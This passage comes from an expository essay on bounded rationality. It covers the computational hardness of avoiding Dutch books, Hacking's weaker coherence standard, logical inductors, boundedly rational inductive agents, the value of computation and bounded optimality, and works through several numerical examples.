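On a dry, calm day, every conjunction in the second set is false, so the agent doesn't face a sure loss. Buying the tickets in other quantities wouldn't help the exploiter, because the agent would still make money on every ticket if the day were dry and calm.

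An agent is safe from a sure loss if there is at least one state in which it does not lose. With 100 basic events and several hundred conjunctions, that state may be one among 10³⁰, and finding it is an NP-complete problem even if each conjunction has only three parts. To be certain of a sure loss, the agent would have to establish that no such state exists, and no known method always does this quickly.

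### What hardness in the worst case leaves open

If P ≠ NP, as experts assume, a problem's NP-completeness implies only that no fast method can solve every instance of it. Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003) caution in *Betting Boolean-Style* that most instances may still be easy. They note that Bayesian inference is even harder in theory, yet software for it works reasonably well in many applications.

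Some kinds of credences are always easy to check for sure losses. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for statements that have at most two parts each and don't link the basic claims in a loop. Checking is also manageable when there are few basic claims, even with very many bets, because 20 claims allow only about a million states.

Column generation can often solve larger cases. The program starts with a handful of states and searches for another that would bring it closer to matching the listed probabilities, so it never has to write out every state. Each search can be hard, but practical solvers are often good at it. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) applies similar methods to markets in logically related bets, where computing coherent prices is intractable in general, even for very simple kinds of bet. It proposes letting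 trades make the prices incoherent and periodically moving them back to a coherent set.

An agent can also settle for a partial check. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint about language models, considers exploiters who can bet on at most k related claims at once. For any fixed k, an agent can check in polynomial time whether such an exploiter could profit from it, but the check can become impractical as k grows. With 1,000 credences, a computer can check all of the roughly 166 million groups of three, but there are more than 10²³ groups of ten, which is too many to check. Partial checks also miss some sure losses. The doctor is safe from anyone who can bet on only five of her claims, but an exploiter who can bet on six can take a little over 3 cents for every dollar staked.

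Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded agent can be coherent only up to some value of k. That doesn't follow from the hardness result, which is about checking credences the agent already has. An agent could imagine a single possible state and give a credence of 1 to every statement true in it and 0 to every other. This takes very little computation and the credences are perfectly coherent, though they would be terrible guides to action. The hard part is keeping credences coherent while making each one fit the evidence.

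The difficulty is different when credences cover all the sentences of arithmetic. Coherence then requires a credence of 1 in every provable sentence and 0 in every refutable one, and work by Gödel, Church and Turing in the 1930s implies that no program can achieve this, however long it runs. If we consider only proofs of up to n symbols, a program can in principle try every string up to that length, so time is again the problem. But Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search finished.

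Bets on arithmetic may also never pay out. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in an open conjecture and 0.3 in its negation. An exploiter could buy a $1 ticket on each from the agent for 60 cents in total, but would never collect the dollar if nobody proved or refuted the conjecture. When bets may never settle, the agent is guaranteed a loss only if its credences sum to more than 1, like the coin bettor's, because it then pays more than $1 for its tickets at the start and gets back at most $1.

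### Whether the exploiter faces the same difficulty

An exploiter has to find a Dutch book before using it, and finding one can be as hard for the exploiter as for the agent. Fortnow and colleagues describe a market where traders bid on logical combinations of events. For example, a trader might offer 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and either B is false or C is true. The auctioneer wants to match bids without risk, which amounts to finding a Dutch book against the traders as a group. If the auctioneer can partly fill bids, deciding whether a match exists is as hard as an NP-complete problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

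This suggests that an agent need not worry much about sure losses that are too hard for it to find, provided its exploiters are no better at computing than it is. On this view, the agent should be judged by its exposure to exploiters with a given amount of computing power. The agent's task is still harder in one respect, because an exploiter needs to find only one Dutch book while the agent has to remove them all.

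Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, apply the same idea to financial markets. They call a market efficient relative to some amount of memory or computing time if no strategy within that limit can profit from past prices. For example, suppose prices move up or down at random for three days, then rise on the fourth if the number of falls in those three days is even and drop if it is odd, and the cycle repeats. A trader who remembers the last three days can predict the fourth and makes money on average, while one who remembers only two can't predict any movement better than chance. The paper proves that such a market exists for every length of memory. It also shows that trading by people with short memories can create profits for those with longer ones. These are average profits rather than sure losses, but they support the idea that an agent's vulnerability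 depends on the abilities of whoever is trying to exploit it.

An exploiter with no more computing power than the agent can still exploit it by building a problem from an answer the exploiter already knows. Suppose an exploiter multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051, then asks an agent to price four tickets on the last digit of that number's smaller prime factor. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the ticket on the correct digit pays $1. An agent with no time to work out the answer might reasonably price each ticket at 25 cents. The exploiter buys the ticket on 3 from the agent and collects a dollar. The agent loses 75 cents in every state of the world, because 8,051 has the same factors in all of them.

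Anyone can factor 8,051 with a little patience, but as numbers get longer, factoring gets harder much faster than multiplying does. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² steps, whereas the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on this gap. With large enough primes, an exploiter with a cheap laptop could take money from an agent with a supercomputer, then reveal the factors so that anyone could check them by multiplying.

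The economist Markus Brunnermeier and three computer scientists, including Arora and Barak, have argued that something similar can happen with financial products. Their talk *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* described a contract that pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index a year later matches the first five digits of a factor of a given 10,000-digit number. A buyer would have to factor the number to work out a fair price.

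More ordinary products can have the same problem. A seller who knows which mortgages are bad can concentrate them in certain bundles, and buyers may be unable to detect the pattern even if they can see every bundle. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, showed that derivatives can increase the cost of one side knowing more than the other, although economists traditionally thought derivatives reduced it. Their model treats detecting the pattern as a search for an unusually dense cluster in a network, as *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* explains. The case is less clear-cut than the one with prime factors, because the seller also has information about the mortgages that buyers lack, and the buyers overpay on average instead of facing a sure loss. The argument also assumes that finding the clusters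 is hard, which nobody has proved.

An agent can protect itself without solving the exploiter's puzzle by quoting a lower price for buying than for selling. These prices rule out a sure loss if some coherent set of credences fits between them. For the factors of 8,051, the agent could offer to buy each ticket for nothing and sell it for $1, which would be safe but would give up any chance of profit. A narrower gap would let it trade with people who know no more than it does, but someone who had chosen the primes could still exploit it.

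### Hacking's weaker requirement

*Logical Induction* (2016) cites Ellery Eells's objection that the usual Dutch book standard is implausibly strong, because a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't can exploit the agent. The philosopher Ian Hacking had already proposed a weaker standard in 1967. Under his standard, a set of bets counts against the agent only if it loses in every state that the agent hasn't ruled out, including any that are logically impossible.

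By this standard, the agent that prices each digit at 25 cents has done nothing wrong. As far as it knows, the smaller factor might end in 1, which would make the exploiter's ticket on 3 worthless. Once it has worked out the factors, it must assign credence 1 to the digit 3 and credence 0 to the others. Similarly, someone filling in the truth table of a complicated formula can become steadily more confident that it is a logical truth, but has to be certain only when every row is complete.

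The doctor doesn't have the same excuse, because there are only eight combinations of genes and she can easily say which of her six claims are true in each. The exploiter's bets lose her money in all eight, so her credences fail Hacking's test even if she has never added up the totals. Under his proposal, an agent is excused for not knowing some logic, but not for failing to combine what it already recognises. This is a much more reasonable demand than full coherence. An agent with an explicit list of the states it considers possible can check its credences against them in time polynomial in the list's length.

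An agent that meets Hacking's requirement is safe from exploiters who have ruled out no states that it hasn't, but it can still lose 75 cents to someone who chose the primes. Logical inductors are based on a related idea, since they are algorithms that only have to withstand traders with limited computing power. The requirement is easiest to meet for an agent that hardly thinks, because an agent that has ruled out almost no states can hold almost any credences without violating it. An agent that thinks further rules out more states, so fewer exploiters know something it doesn't, but it also has more to keep consistent.

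## Agents that learn to avoid exploitation without knowing all of logic

Hacking's standard never requires an agent to work out more logic than it already has, so an agent can meet it forever while losing money on the same kind of bet every day. Under two stricter theories, an agent may make mistakes at first but must learn from them. Logical induction applies this requirement to credences, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices.

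### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe logical induction as a weaker version of the Dutch book standard. It requires only that no efficient betting strategy can keep making money from the agent forever.

Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell shares at the prices it sets. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The prover is slow, so the agent has to price most sentences long before the prover reaches them.

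The exploiters are traders, which are programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader's computing time on day n can grow only polynomially with n.

We calculate the total value of a trader's cash and shares under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that the trader risks losing only a limited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

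Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it had spent by day 9, when the shares might still have been worthless. It is guaranteed to be $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100. Because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not, the agent is not a logical inductor.

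The definition also covers bets that never pay out. If an agent prices an open conjecture and its negation at 30 cents each, a trader can buy a share in both for 60 cents. Together the shares are worth exactly $1, because every labelling makes one of the two sentences true, and the trader can repeat the purchase every day. *Logical Induction* counts this as exploitation even though the trader may never collect any cash, so its standard is stricter in this respect than a ban on losses that an exploiter could collect.

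### Why the prices settle down

If an inductor's price for some sentence never converged, it would keep moving between two levels, for example falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader's profits would be unlimited, so the price must converge.

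One complication in the full proof is the trader's risk. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on would profit each time, but there would be no limit to how much it could lose. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share.

A trader's orders must also change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they could exploit any price. When their orders change continuously, there is always a price between buying and selling at which they do neither.

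The trader can meet both conditions by starting to buy when the price falls to 45 cents, holding a full share once it reaches 40, starting to sell when it rises to 55, and selling everything by 60. It earns at least 10 cents per cycle, and its net loss can never exceed 45 cents.

Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent:

- If a provable sentence's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. The price must therefore approach $1. By the same reasoning, the price of a refutable sentence must approach zero.
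- Suppose two sentences can't both be true, and each settles at 30 cents while "one or the other" settles at 80. A trader could buy the two parts for 60 cents and sell the combination for 80. The shares cancel out in every labelling, leaving a profit of 20 cents. The price of the combination must therefore approach the sum of the other two.

A theorem by Haim Gaifman shows that these conditions are enough to make the limiting prices a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the theory, so no Dutch book works against them.

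If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's price also stays away from certainty. Suppose the price fell towards zero instead. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25, and so on. The trader would never risk more than $1, but if the sentence were true, each share would be worth $1 and their total value would have no limit.

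### Learning faster than the prover

Coherence in the limit does not by itself protect an agent from exploitation. A program could price two incompatible claims about a calculation at $1 each until the calculation finished, then correct the prices. It would be coherent in the limit, but on any given day it would be open to sure losses on every calculation still running.

A logical inductor must do better, because traders can profit from patterns. Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes far longer than the last. On day n, the agent prices the claim that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the prover to confirm the claim, and then buy another. It would gain at least 10 cents each time without its risk growing. The inductor's prices on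 day n must therefore approach $1, even if the prover won't check the nth output for another million years. *Logical Induction* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

This guarantee limits the exploiter from the previous section who multiplied two primes and then bet on the factors. Suppose an efficient program chooses new primes every day without randomness. A trader could run the same program and buy shares in the right answers, so a logical inductor must eventually price those answers near $1, even if factoring the numbers directly is intractable. The guarantee doesn't cover an exploiter who chooses primes by rolling dice, because no trader in the theory could reproduce the rolls.

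### Building a logical inductor

On day n, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* considers the first n traders on a list that contains every polynomial-time trader. It gives each trader a range of budgets and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then combines all the trades into one, with less weight on traders further down the list and on larger budgets, and searches for prices at which the combined trade would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders respond continuously to prices. The permitted gains shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, so the combination can't exploit the prices. If any trader on the list could exploit them, the combination could too, so no trader on the list can.

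The same method works with other lists of traders. An inductor that considers only traders running in at most about n² steps would run faster but miss some patterns, and a longer time limit would have the opposite effect. Greater capability therefore reduces exposure in the precise sense that an agent with more computing power can protect itself against a larger class of exploiters.

This protection takes a great deal of computation. *Logical Induction* calls the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" and says they are not intended for practical use. It doesn't give a definite running time for its algorithm, because that depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. The paper also leaves as an open problem the trade-off between how long the agent computes each day and how many days its prices take to settle.

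### Agents that choose

A logical inductor only sets prices, and using those prices to make decisions is hard. To calculate expected utility, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took an option that it is not going to take, and logical induction doesn't guarantee sensible answers to such questions.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid these questions by having the agent learn only from rewards it has actually received. In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, states an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

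It compares itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis when the promise is higher than its own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. In the limit, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
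2. It covers every hypothesis. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence against it. It gets this evidence by testing the hypothesis, which means choosing the recommended option. The rewards in the tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. An agent that meets both must earn rewards as high as those reliable hypotheses promise.

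### Betting on the digits of pi

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0.6 and an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, but this is almost certainly infeasible. It seems more sensible to treat the digit as a coin toss worth 0.5 and take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show how an agent can learn to do this.

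In round t, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payment and a payment equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi. The digit's position doubles each round, so calculating it soon takes longer than the agent has. Suppose the guaranteed payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and half of the digits are 1 in each kind of round.

| Policy | Average when payment is 0.3 | Average when payment is 0.6 | Overall average |
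|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the payment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Always take the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Take whichever is worth more | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

One hypothesis recommends the fixed payment and predicts exactly that amount. Its prediction is always correct, so tests can never count against it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least as high as the payment.

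Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so it can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when the payment is 0.6. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn 0.55 on average, which it can do only by following the bottom row in nearly every round.

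The argument assumes that the agent can't find a pattern in the digits. That seems likely, but nobody has proved it. If there were a pattern that was easy to find, a hypothesis that used it could predict higher earnings, and the agent would have to learn to earn more.

### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each auction, the hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets.

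A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and can no longer outbid the others. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round so that it can try again. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances eventually add up to more than any given amount, so none is shut out permanently, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

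The accounts also limit overestimation. No balance is ever negative, so the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the total of the allowances. The average overestimate therefore shrinks to zero.

### Immunity to money extraction

Theorem 3 of the paper bears most directly on exposure to dominated strategies. If some option in every round guarantees a reward of at least L, and a hypothesis within the time limit can identify that option and calculate L, then the agent's average reward is at least L in the limit. If L changes from round to round, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L in the limit.

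The proof is similar to the argument for the fixed payment. A hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed option and predicts a reward of L never overestimates, so the agent's own estimate must be at least L in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least L on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. If an agent can always secure L, nobody can keep its average below L forever. The agent doesn't need coherent credences for this, and the paper leaves open whether a stronger version of its criterion would also imply coherence.

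This immunity has two limits. First, the theory assumes rewards are numbers, which rules out circular preferences like the traveller's. Second, the agent considers only the current round, although its choice may affect which options it gets later. Suppose an exploiter repeats a two-round scheme. The agent accepts or refuses an offer in the first round, and that choice determines its only option in the second.

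| First choice | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Accepting guarantees 0.6 in the first round, so by Theorem 3 the agent must learn to accept nearly every time. It then earns 0.7 per pair of rounds when it could have earned 1.0, so its strategy is strictly dominated. Treating each pair of rounds as a single choice would solve this problem, but only for schemes that fit within a pair. To be immune to money extraction, an agent therefore needs foresight as well as learning.

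### Exploiters with as much computing power as the agent

Two other theorems show how much computation such an agent needs. According to Theorem 1, an agent can cover every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit if its own time limit is larger by a factor that grows without bound. This growth can be as slow as one likes, but it is necessary because the agent has to consider more and more hypotheses.

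Theorem 2 shows that the agent needs the extra time, except in trivial cases. If the agent could run within the limit, a hypothesis could run the agent's program within the same limit, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. But it would reject the hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, and so would fail to cover it.

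An agent therefore cannot cover every hypothesis that runs as fast as it does, however much computing power it has. More power lets it cover more hypotheses, but an exploiter that runs as fast as the agent may still be able to predict its choices and design offers accordingly.

Even so, the exploiter may not always profit. The hypothesis in the proof promises a reward of 1, but the option it recommends might pay nothing. Theorem 3 also holds however powerful the exploiter is. If the agent can always refuse and keep 0.5, it will learn to earn at least 0.5 on average, even against an exploiter that predicts all its choices. The paper confirms this for a simple adversarial offer, in which an option pays only if the agent doesn't take it.

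The protection depends on the agent having a safe option that is easy to recognise. If every option might pay nothing, the agent's guaranteed reward is zero, so Theorem 3 gives it no protection. An exploiter that can predict the agent may then be able to keep its rewards very low.

### Losses while learning

Both theories set standards for the long run and allow large losses before then. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. In the paper's example, the agent prices every sentence at zero on day 23, so a trader could take a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing. The agent would still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because the trader's gains that day are finite.

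No one can calculate in general how long the losses might last. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any price below $1, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price that was not above its required level after the deadline. The first search would succeed if the sentence were provable, and the second would succeed if it were not, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no program can compute such deadlines.

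Boundedly rational inductive agents have a further weakness, because their guarantee concerns only averages. Suppose refusing an exploiter's offer always gives a reward of 0.5 and accepting gives 0, but a hypothesis recommends accepting and predicts a reward of 1. The agent can't estimate 1 in nearly every round without overestimating, so it rejects this hypothesis infinitely often. It must then keep testing the hypothesis by accepting the offer, infinitely many times. The tests become rarer and the average loss shrinks to zero, but the total loss grows without limit. By contrast, a trader with a finite tolerance for risk can't make unlimited total gains against a logical inductor.

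We can calculate a limit on these losses for the auction agent. Suppose the first hypothesis on its list recommends refusing and promises 0.5. After one round, the hypothesis has a large enough balance to bid 0.5. Refusing always earns the promised 0.5, so the hypothesis can keep bidding that much, and the winning bid never falls below 0.5 again. The agent's total loss, compared with always refusing, is therefore at most the sum of the allowances plus 0.5 for the first round. With the paper's example allowance, this limit is about 24 after a million rounds, while always refusing would have earned 500,000.

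However, a small allowance can delay the agent's switch to a better option. If a new option guarantees 0.6 but only the tenth hypothesis recommends it, that hypothesis can't win until its balance exceeds 0.5. Until then, the agent makes a dominated choice by taking 0.5 when it could have 0.6. The table compares the paper's allowance with a larger one that also meets the paper's conditions.

| Allowance to hypothesis i in round n | Largest loss to the exploiter in a million rounds | Rounds before hypothesis 10 can outbid 0.5 |
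|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | About 24 | More than 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n × i²) | About 3,300 | Fewer than 1,000 |

With the larger allowance, the agent discovers the better option much sooner but spends more on testing bad advice. Its performance in any realistic amount of time therefore depends on which hypotheses come first on its list, and the theorems about the limit provide no rule for ordering them.

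## When further reasoning costs more than it saves

The auction agent could find better options quickly only by spending more on bad advice. An agent faces a similar trade-off whenever it checks its own dispositions for dominated strategies, because checking uses time and energy, which the agent also values. If thinking used neither, a coherent agent would have no reason to stop.

### Free information

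An agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. This theorem is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and adds that Ramsey also knew it.

The umbrella example illustrates the proof. As before, the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain. Suppose the walker can check a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. The table divides each option's expected utility between the two possible forecasts.

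| Option | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.56 × 5 = 2.8 | 0.44 × 5 = 2.2 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 | 4 |

A walker who ignores the forecast has to choose one row for both columns and can expect at most 5. Checking it lets the walker choose the better row in each column and expect 2.8 + 3.2 = 6. Checking can't lower the most the walker can expect, because the walker could still choose the same row in both columns. The same holds for any number of options and forecasts, since the largest entry from each column, added together, come to at least the largest row total.

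Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change what the agent is deciding about, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The agent must also expect to update by conditionalisation and then choose the best option, which rules out the ticket holder who knew that someone would brainwash her. The theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. An agent that follows this theory may refuse a free look if it expects the look to lead to an act that is bad news.

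The proof also depends on the independence axiom. Arbital's person prefers gamble B to gamble A, but would switch to A's certain million if the first die showed a 9. Suppose she can choose between A and B now, or look at the first die for free and then choose. If she looks and sees a 9, she will take the million, so looking amounts to choosing A. She would rather have B, so she refuses to look, and would pay a penny to choose before looking. Paying is a strictly dominated strategy, because she could look for free and still choose B.

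In the proof, the best choice in each column is also part of the best overall plan. Her preferences make this false, so a sophisticated chooser who foresees her own decision has a reason to avoid information. Pettigrew notes that the result also changes under some rival theories of choice, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

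For an ordinary coherent agent, the assumption most likely to fail is that getting the information doesn't itself reduce utility. Using the forecast raises the walker's expected utility by 1, so if checking it lowers utility by more than that, the walker should decide without it.

### The value of a computation

Unlike checking a forecast, thinking brings in no new facts from outside. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still applies to it, as long as the agent regards the thinking as a way of learning. This means that the agent's present credence in any claim must equal the average of the credences it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely it considers each one.

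Thinking can therefore be valuable, and so can anything that shortens it. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a safe containing a secret number worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 reveal nothing about the secret number, but people would pay to learn them because they cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

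The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this idea precise in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that a computation's value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that if every computation lowers utility by the same amount, the average number of computations such an agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. A perfect forecast would raise the walker's expected utility from 5 to 7, so if each computation subtracts 0.1, a walker following the best policy performs at most 20 on average.

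A single decision can take much longer than the average. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. It can simulate the second option before choosing. At a suitable cost per simulation, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Any two simulations have a 4/9 chance of cancelling out, so no fixed number is always enough. When the agent stops, it has a credence of 0.8 in one of the two possible chances, so it will be wrong about which is correct one time in five.

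The same example shows why agents shouldn't look only one computation ahead. After one simulated failure, the second option looks worse than the first. One success would only bring it level, so one more simulation can't improve the decision. But two successes would make the second option better, so running more simulations can be worthwhile if each takes little enough compute. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues computing whenever the one-step rule does, but the one-step rule often stops too early.

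### How much loss is worth leaving

*Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) treats the value of a decision and the cost of reaching it as separate curves, and looks for the point where value exceeds cost by the most. We can apply the same method to an agent that checks its dispositions before it meets an exploiter. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

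Suppose that thinking costs the agent 5 an hour, and that after t hours its expected loss from dominated strategies it hasn't yet found is 100e^(−kt), where k measures how fast it thinks. With k = 1, the expected loss falls from 100 to about 37 after one hour, 14 after two and 5 after three.

Thinking reduces the loss at an hourly rate of k times whatever remains. The agent should continue while this rate exceeds the cost of thinking, 5 an hour, and stop when the remaining loss is 5/k. If the loss starts at 100 and k = 1, this takes ln 20 hours, or about 3. In general, the loss that remains equals the hourly cost of thinking divided by k.

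| Case | Hours of thought | Cost of thinking | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.0 | 15.0 | 5 |
| Agent thinks twice as fast | 1.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Thinking costs half as much | 3.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Stakes are ten times higher | 5.3 | 26.5 | 5 |

Faster thinking reduces the remaining loss but never removes it. Higher stakes make the agent think for longer, but it still stops at the same expected loss. If the initial loss is below 5/k, the agent shouldn't think at all.

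The result about stakes depends on the exponential curve. If the expected loss after t hours were 100/(1 + t), the agent would stop after about 3.5 hours with a loss of 22 remaining. With stakes ten times higher, it would stop after about 13 hours with a loss of 71 remaining. Some loss remains on either curve because the checking has no end. If a check does have an end, like going through the doctor's eight combinations of genes, completing it may well be worthwhile and would remove the loss entirely.

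The illustration also assumes that the exploiter doesn't respond to the agent's stopping rule. An exploiter who knows that the agent stops after three hours can look for an offer whose sure loss would take the agent four hours to find, just as someone can choose primes too large for the agent to recover. The agent's average loss over randomly chosen offers would then be a poor guide to its actual losses.

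Stopping at the right time can also look like a bias. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that loses a little utility each time it reads one of a series of signals about whether a claim is true. After a certain number, the agent expects to gain less from another signal than it would lose by reading it, so it ignores the rest. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs may therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If the early signals favour one side, the agent already inclined that way may become confident enough to stop, while the other reads on and finds stronger evidence for the other side.

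### Judging programmes instead of choices

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian propose judging the program that produces an agent's choices instead of the choices. A chess program that always found the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would run out of time and lose every game. Under this proposal, an agent's feasible set consists of the behaviours, including their delays, that some program can produce on its machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected utility across the situations the agent may face.

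*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game much like the earlier bet on a mathematical sentence. A player is given a random odd number of about 30 digits and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. Testing whether the number is prime subtracts 2 from the player's payoff.

| Program | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
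|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Answer "prime" without testing | 2 | −1,000 |
| Answer "not prime" without testing | −1,000 | 2 |
| Test the number, then answer | 0 | 0 |
| Answer correctly at no cost | 2 | 2 |

As in that bet, only an ideal agent can use the strategy in the bottom row, which strictly dominates passing. For any other agent, no available strategy dominates passing. An agent can therefore run a program that is undominated among the feasible ones and still make a choice that is dominated in the full set of strategies.

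This works only if we judge programs over a range of numbers. For any particular number, one of the two programs that answer without testing gives the correct answer in almost no time. Halpern and Pass point out that this program is the best response to that number, although the player could not identify it without already knowing the answer.

### Whether this answers the worry

Bounded optimality gives a good answer to the charge that an agent is irrational for leaving itself exposed to a loss. If every feasible program that avoids the loss would do worse overall, the agent has nothing to correct. But some losses are still mistakes by this standard. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters and may not finish one letter before the next arrives. On the same hardware, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks, from quick to slow, did about 7 per cent better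 than the best single network at the most productive letter rate, so a machine that used only one network would be making an avoidable mistake.

But redefining the set of available strategies doesn't reduce what an exploiter can take. The agent that prices each possible last digit of a prime factor at 25 cents still loses 75 cents, even if no feasible program could have done better. A bounded-optimal agent may also become open to criticism without changing, because a faster machine makes new programs feasible and one of them may dominate the program the agent already runs.

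An appeal to costs can also justify too much. Halpern and Pass use the cost of analysing alternatives to explain why established Harvard professors took up new health plans less often than their new colleagues did. They concede that, for any strategy a computer can carry out, we can set the costs of all others high enough to make it dominant. They reply that people do continue with strategies they know aren't the best, because switching takes effort. That may be true, but it supports a particular explanation only if we can measure the effort independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

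It therefore seems best to keep the two comparisons separate. Comparing an agent's strategy with all possible strategies shows how exposed the agent is, while comparing it with the feasible ones shows how much of that exposure the agent could avoid. Bounded optimality explains why we shouldn't blame an agent for exposure it couldn't avoid, but it does this by judging the agent only against feasible strategies, which leaves the exposure itself unchanged.

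### Games in which thinking has a cost

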